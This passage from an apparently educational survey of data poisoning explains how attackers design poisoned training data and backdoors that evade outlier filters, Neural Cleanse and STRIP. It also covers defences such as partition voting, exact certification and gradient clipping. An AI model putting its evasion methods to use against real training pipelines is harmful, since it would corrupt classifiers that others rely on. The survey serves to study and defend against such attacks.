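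The simplest filters remove outliers. The road-sign company could average the features of all its stop-sign photographs and discard any that are far from the average. It could also look for wrong labels by asking staff to check the photographs or by flagging labels to which a trained model gives a very low probability. A slower method is to train the model with and without a photograph and discard it if it makes the model less accurate. The company can also inspect the features that a deep network computes in its last layers. A photograph labelled "speed limit" whose features resemble those of stop signs is suspicious even if its pixels look normal.

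Some defences examine the trained model instead. Neural Cleanse searches for one small change to images that makes the model put every kind of image in the same class, because a backdoor with a fixed trigger makes such a change possible. STRIP blends an input with random other images. This usually makes the model's prediction less certain, but if the input contains a fixed trigger, the prediction tends to stay the same.

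Simple black-box poison tends to leave more obvious signs. Label flipping leaves wrong labels, and a fixed trigger repeats the same pattern in many images, usually with wrong labels. Clean-label poison made on a surrogate has correct labels and only slightly altered pixels, so a person may notice nothing. But feature collision gives a photograph of a dog the internal features of a bird, and a check of those features could find this.

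Knowing more about the model does not necessarily make poison harder to detect, because an attacker who optimises only for harm will often produce conspicuous outliers. In the ridge example, the most harmful point lay far outside the range of the clean data, and keeping it within that range reduced the harm from 20.1 to 3.8.

### Trading strength for stealth

*Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Frederickson, Moore and colleagues, 2018) examined this problem in the 2015 attack on feature selection by Xiao, Biggio and colleagues. Frederickson's team used the attack to poison lasso models trained on spam emails, credit applications and votes in the US House of Representatives. For each data set, they mixed two poisoned points with 40 ordinary ones and ran four outlier detectors. Three of the detectors gave the poisoned points the highest scores on all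 three data sets.

Their remedy was to subtract a penalty from the attacker's objective:

A′(x) = A(x) − φΛ(x)

Here A(x) is the harm done by a poisoned point x, Λ(x) measures how easily a detector would find it, and φ is the weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. The optimisation loop stays the same, except that the attacker now follows dA/dx − φ dΛ/dx. Ideally for the attacker, Λ would match the defender's detector. An attacker who doesn't know the detector has to guess one, just as they would use a surrogate for an unknown model.

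Frederickson and colleagues tested a version in which the penalty Λ is zero while the poisoned point is within a chosen distance of its nearest neighbour, and infinite beyond that. The attacker sets the strength of the attack by choosing this distance, so φ no longer matters. With a distance limit of 1, the detectors rarely gave the poisoned points the highest scores. Frederickson and colleagues also tried a penalty that grows with the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, but left it out of their experiments. It often trapped the attack in a local optimum, because the k-th neighbour changes abruptly as the point moves.

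In a test on artificial data, one poisoned point among 50 ordinary ones lowered the model's accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8% when there was no filter. The defender then discarded any point too far from its nearest neighbour, using distance limits of 1, 3 and 5. Poisoned points designed to stay within these limits lowered accuracy only to 94.1%, 94.2% and 93.9% respectively, about a quarter of the drop without a filter. If the attacker designed the point for a looser limit than the defender used, the filter removed it and the attack had no effect.

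These figures suggest that knowing the exact threshold would have helped the attacker little. An attacker who assumed the strictest filter would have lowered accuracy by about 2.0 points, and even the loosest filter allowed a drop of only 2.2. The figures also give little support to the paper's advice that the defender should choose a very sensitive detector, which would discard genuine new data whenever the data change over time. But the example was two-dimensional and had only one poisoned point, and the attacker knew what kind of filter the defender used.

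### Poison designed for a known filter

Knowing the filter is a separate advantage from knowing the model, and an attacker may have either without the other.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018; journal version 2021) assumes an attacker who has the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, and who designs the poison to satisfy the filter's rules. The defender calculates the filter from the mixture of clean and poisoned data, discards a fixed share of each class (5%, for example) and trains a linear classifier on the rest. The table lists the five filters.

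| Filter | What it discards |
|---|---|
| L2 | examples far from the average of their class |
| Slab | examples far from that average along the line joining the two class averages |
| Loss | examples that a model trained on all the data fits badly |
| SVD | examples that lie largely outside the directions in which most of the data vary |
| k-NN | examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

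None of the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tested got past these filters. One of the two ideas behind their own attacks is to put poisoned examples close together. If six of them are at the same point, each has five neighbours at a distance of zero, so the k-NN filter treats them as more normal than almost any clean example. For two-class SVMs and logistic regression, Koh and colleagues proved that the attacker can put all the poison at two distinct points without weakening the attack. This also saves computation, because the attacker only has to optimise two positions.

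Clustering does not get poison past a filter based on class averages, because a small share of poison barely changes those averages. The second idea is therefore to treat the filter as a constraint and search for the most harmful points it will accept. To avoid solving the full two-level problem, one of the attacks first picks a bad model with high test error but low training error. It then looks for poison that would make training produce that model, much as Gradient Canceling does. The attacker can also require the poison to have a low loss under the bad model, which helps the poison pass the loss filter.

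With 3% poison, the attacks raised the error of a linear SVM from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. Koh and colleagues also found that stronger regularisation can make the model more vulnerable, because it becomes less able to fit the few poisoned points. The defender in these tests did not tune regularisation on trusted data, although such tuning had helped against indiscriminate poison.

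The results show that a filter's success against older attacks is weak evidence that it will stop new ones, but they do not show that poison can escape every check. Koh and colleagues considered only automatic filters, and note that a person might still notice the poison. Many identical examples would also be easy to find by searching for duplicates, although an attacker could make small changes to each copy.

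### Stealth without knowing the defence

In their 2026 study of regression, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave the attacker the training data, features, model and objective, but not the defence. The attacker balances harm against the risk of detection:

maximise αL(V, w(P)) − (1 − α)R(P)

L(V, w(P)) is the trained model's error on clean data, and R is the detection risk. At α = 1, the attacker cares only about harm, and at α = 0.1, the attacker cares mostly about stealth. The attacker scales the two terms so that neither dominates just because its values are larger.

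To define R, the attacker draws one line a distance σ above the clean regression line and another the same distance below it, where σ is the typical error of the clean model. R is the product of the poison's losses on these two lines. For a single poisoned point at a vertical distance r from the clean line, and ignoring the regularisation term, this is

R = (r² − σ²)²/4

With σ = 1, the risk is 0.25 at r = 0, zero at r = 1 and 16 at r = 3. The attacker therefore prefers points about as far from the line as ordinary noise would put them.

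Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested this attack on data about loans, heart disease, house prices and energy use. They compared an unprotected model with models protected by three defences. TRIM, introduced by Jagielski and colleagues, repeatedly picks the part of the data with the lowest loss and retrains on it. SEVER removes examples with unusual gradients, and Huber regression reduces the influence of large errors. When the attack was mostly stealthy, most of the defences left the model with a higher error than no defence. Even when the attacker cared only about harm, some defences helped only at low poisoning rates, such as those below 15%.

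A filter can be worse than no defence because it discards clean data. TRIM removes a number of examples set in advance, and if the poison fits the model better than some genuine but noisy points, it removes the genuine ones. The unprotected model's error was lower when the attacker put more weight on stealth, so part of the problem is that filtering does harm even when there is little damage to prevent. Some of the poisoning rates were far higher than in most experiments on images. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues justify them with the example of a factory whose sensors all have the same security flaw.

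The BayesClean defence fits a regression model that estimates its own uncertainty, then discards points that fall outside a band around the prediction. Poison that conflicts with the clean data widens the band, which reduces the number of clean points discarded. The defender doesn't need to guess the poisoning rate. BayesClean did better than most of the other defences when more than 20–30% of the data was poison, and at lower rates it did about as well as they did. The attack in these tests did not take BayesClean into account, so an attacker who knew about it might do better.

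A backdoor attacker can hide poison with even less information. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, assume no access to the victim's architecture or training procedure. Their attack changes each image differently, by at most 4 on the 0–255 scale, and moves it to a region of feature space with few clean examples. Suppose that poison makes up a share ρ of the training data, and that p and q are the densities of clean and poisoned examples at some point. If the clean examples there all belong to other classes, an ideal classifier gives the attacker's label the probability

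ρq / [(1 − ρ)p + ρq]

If a fraction ρ = 1% of the training set is poisoned, poisoned examples make up 1% of the data in a region where the poisoned and clean distributions have equal density, but 91% where the poisoned distribution is 1,000 times as dense. Few clean examples lie in the second kind of region, so further training on clean data does little to remove the backdoor.

On CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, Wang and colleagues' backdoor still worked 79.4% of the time after the defender had fine-tuned the model on a small clean set. None of the six older attacks worked more than 8.6% of the time. Neural Cleanse did not flag the models, and STRIP did not distinguish triggered images from clean ones. Another defence, SampDetox, reduced the success rate to 17.0%, still the highest of the seven attacks. The poisoned images carried the attacker's label, so a person checking labels could still find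 them.

The attacker benefited from a good surrogate. On CIFAR-10, the main tests used a surrogate with the same architecture as the victim. In a separate test with simpler surrogates, the attack succeeded over 99% of the time when no defence was used, whatever the surrogate's size. But after one type of fine-tuning, it succeeded 78.7% of the time with the largest surrogate and 12.9% with the smallest.

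### StingRay against three defences

Suciu and colleagues tested StingRay, their targeted clean-label attack, against three defences that do not look for outliers. Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) measures how much each training example harms the model's accuracy and discards the worst. Targeted RONI adds each training example to several small training sets and checks how often this causes the model to misclassify one particular input, which the defender must already know the model gets wrong. Micromodels trains separate models on data from different periods and has them vote on which examples are safe. It assumes that an attack is short and affects only a few of the models.

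The attacker had full knowledge of the victim. The table shows how many of the successful attacks each defence repaired. The figures in brackets give the model's performance after the defence, as a share of its performance without an attack.

| Victim | RONI | Targeted RONI | Micromodels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware detector | 0% (0.98) | 15% (0.98) | rejected all training examples |
| Predictor of exploited software flaws | 0% (0.97) | 40% (0.67) | 0% (0.33) |
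| Predictor of data breaches | timed out | 20% (0.96) | 55% (0.91) |

RONI and its targeted version test one example at a time, while StingRay needed an average of about 77 poisoned apps to change the malware detector's output. Each app alone could therefore have a very small effect. StingRay also has a step that discards poison with too large an effect, but the number of poisoned apps and the success rate were the same in earlier runs without this step, so it is unclear how much the step contributed.

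Targeted RONI did best on software flaws, where the attacker could change only the features taken from Twitter and used few poisoned examples. But it also removed enough good data to reduce the model's performance by a third. Micromodels suited the data-breach predictor because many of its features were measured over time.

RONI often failed to finish on the malware data, so the results there cover only 97 attacks. None of the defences was practical for the image classifier, because both versions of RONI would have had to train more than 50,000 networks for each threshold and the images had no reliable dates for Micromodels to use.

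### A guarantee from counting votes

Filters depend on what poison looks like, and an attacker can change that. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, instead limit how many models each poisoned example can reach. The defender:

1. assigns every training example to one of k groups, using a rule that depends only on the example itself (for images, the remainder when k divides the sum of the pixel values);
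2. trains a separate model on each group;
3. gives each new input the label that most of the models choose.

Adding or removing one training example changes only one group, and so at most one vote. If the winning label has n₁ votes and its strongest rival has n₂, the answer stays the same as long as the attacker adds or removes no more than

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

examples. The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

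Suppose the road-sign company trains ten models, and seven classify a photograph as a stop sign while three classify it as a speed-limit sign. Each changed vote cuts the lead of four by two. The company can tolerate two changed votes, which would make the result 5–5, if ties go to "stop sign", but only one if they go to "speed limit". Altering a photograph counts as removing one example and adding another, because the altered version may belong to a different group. A limit of two therefore covers two added photographs but only one alteration.

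This argument holds whatever the attacker knows. They may have the company's data, grouping rule, architecture, hyperparameters and seeds, and may place every poisoned example in a different group. The formula already allows for the worst case, in which each poisoned example changes a vote. The argument also applies if the company's data may already contain poison. A limit of two then means that clean data would have given the same answer, provided that the two datasets differ by at most two examples.

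The training procedure must be deterministic, because the theorem assumes that a group with unchanged data still produces the same model. Levine and Feizi therefore sorted the examples within each group and fixed the seeds, which don't have to be secret.

For at least half of the test images, the method guaranteed that the answer would not change despite more than 500 added images on MNIST, 20 on a German traffic-sign data set and nine on CIFAR-10. Nine is only 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and many of the attacks described earlier poisoned 500 images. Those attacks might still fail against the vote, but the guarantee does not rule them out. It also covers only whether the answer changes, and the answer may be wrong even without poisoning. Splitting the data usually makes the models less accurate too, because each trains on fewer images. With ten models, the road-sign company has only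 about 100 photographs for each.

If the attacker can change only labels, each model can safely learn from all the images as long as it uses only its own group's labels. This raised the guarantee to more than 600 changed labels on MNIST, with over 93% accuracy, and more than 300 on CIFAR-10.

Later work has extended the method. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors that depend on poisoned training data. The company can count votes on an image with a trigger as it does on any other image. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantees by reusing each example in several models in a structured way. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies the vote to graphs, such as the citation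 networks that Metattack poisons, by assigning every link or label to exactly one group.

The small numbers for CIFAR-10 may partly reflect a limit on any defence. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness when each model needs as little data as possible to learn. The conjecture is unproven, and a constant factor can be large in practice.

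### Exact certificates

Counting votes can underestimate a model's robustness, because it assumes that one poisoned example is enough to change a model's answer. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many label changes each model can withstand. In the road-sign vote, where "stop sign" leads 7–3 and wins ties, an attacker has to change three votes. If changing each vote takes at least four label changes, the attacker needs at least 12 in total, and the company can tolerate 11 instead of two. The paper found that a few robust models can give stronger guarantees than many weak ones. The exact calculation applies only to sufficiently wide neural networks, and the paper calls for similar methods for networks of finite width.

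Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, certify a single model trained in the usual way, without splitting the data. They write the possible changes to the data, every training step and the final test as one large optimisation problem. A solver then searches for harmful poisons and calculates an upper limit on the harm that any permitted poison can do. Any poison it finds is a real attack, so the worst possible harm is at least as large as the harm that poison does. When the most harmful poison found reaches the upper limit, the defender knows the worst possible attack and the exact harm it does.

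Sosnin and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the data, architecture, hyperparameters, initial weights and data order. The guarantee therefore also covers any grey-box attacker with the same limits on what they can change, since knowing less gives them no new options. But it applies to only one seed and data order, so a company that retrains with a different seed needs a new certificate.

So far, the method works only for very small problems. All the models had a single layer, and the training sets contained 80 to 320 examples. On an artificial data set of 100 points, the solver could prove within an hour which attack was worst only if the attacker changed fewer than six labels. With more changes, its upper limit was still valid but not necessarily exact. Earlier methods, which approximate each training step, could not guarantee any accuracy in these experiments.

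### Limiting the pull of each example

In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) looked for a signal common to many kinds of poison. They found that poisoned examples usually produced larger gradients than clean ones, and that these gradients pointed in different directions from the clean ones. The difference was especially clear when a model that already fitted the clean data was trained further on poison. They therefore limited how much any example could change the model, instead of finding and removing the poison.

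They did this with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), a training method designed to protect the privacy of training data. It first shortens every gradient g that is longer than a limit C:

g → g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

One defence clips each image's gradient to a maximum length, C, during training and then adds random noise. Suppose clean images have gradients of length 1, one poisoned image has a gradient of length 10, and C is 1. Clipping shortens the poisoned image's gradient by nine tenths and leaves the clean gradients unchanged. The defender doesn't need to know which image is poisoned or what the attacker wants.

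Clipping worked well against a single poisoned example. Hong and colleagues used feature collision to attack models that the victim trained further on poisoned data, and counted an attack as successful if the target was misclassified after any epoch. For logistic regression on shopping records, clipping reduced the attack's success rate from 46.6% to 9.3%. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, clipping reduced it from 50% to 21%, but the network lost 48% of its accuracy. Looser clipping combined with noise gave about the same protection on CIFAR-10, and the network lost only 15%.

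An attacker can make up for clipping by adding more poisoned examples. On the shopping records, attackers who could use several poisoned examples succeeded at least 94.7% of the time at every clipping limit tested, although the strictest limit raised the average number they needed from 1.1 to 5.4. Strong noise reduced their success rate to 7.1%, but the model lost about 75% of its accuracy, which made it nearly useless.

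Results for indiscriminate poisoning were also mixed. When the attacker added examples with random wrong labels, equal in number to 40% of the clean data, clipping reduced the relative loss of accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%. Against a stronger attack by Steinhardt and colleagues, clipping with a tight limit increased the relative loss from 17.8% to 21.7%. Hong and colleagues call the stronger attack unrealistic because its 4,320 poisoned images were copies of just three pictures. But Koh and colleagues had shown that an attacker can deliberately concentrate poison in this way to get past a filter.

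Hong and colleagues did not test gradient matching. It could be harder to stop because it optimises only the direction of the poison's gradient, which clipping doesn't change.

### What secrecy and randomness can add

Secrecy can make an attack less likely to succeed. Hiding most of the features from StingRay's attacker protected the malware detector far better than RONI did. But some secrets give little protection. In Frederickson and colleagues' example, keeping the filter's threshold secret would have gained the defender only about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' attacker did not need to know the defence at all. Attackers can easily recover other secrets, as Wang and Gong showed for the regularisation strength. Frederickson and colleagues point to computer security, where systems that depend on an attacker's ignorance have proved ineffective.

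Random choices in training can also weaken poison that depends on one particular run. Chance differences between training runs made some of StingRay's attacks on images fail, and Suciu and colleagues suggest that variation in the trained weights could reduce the threat. But attackers can prepare for this by making poison that works across many random seeds, as MetaPoison and metagradient descent do.

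A company can use secrecy and random seeds alongside other defences, but it should test those defences against an attacker who knows the secret. Koh and colleagues recommend this because a defender cannot be sure what an attacker has learned. For example, a company that relied on hidden features might not find out that the list of features had leaked until after an attack.
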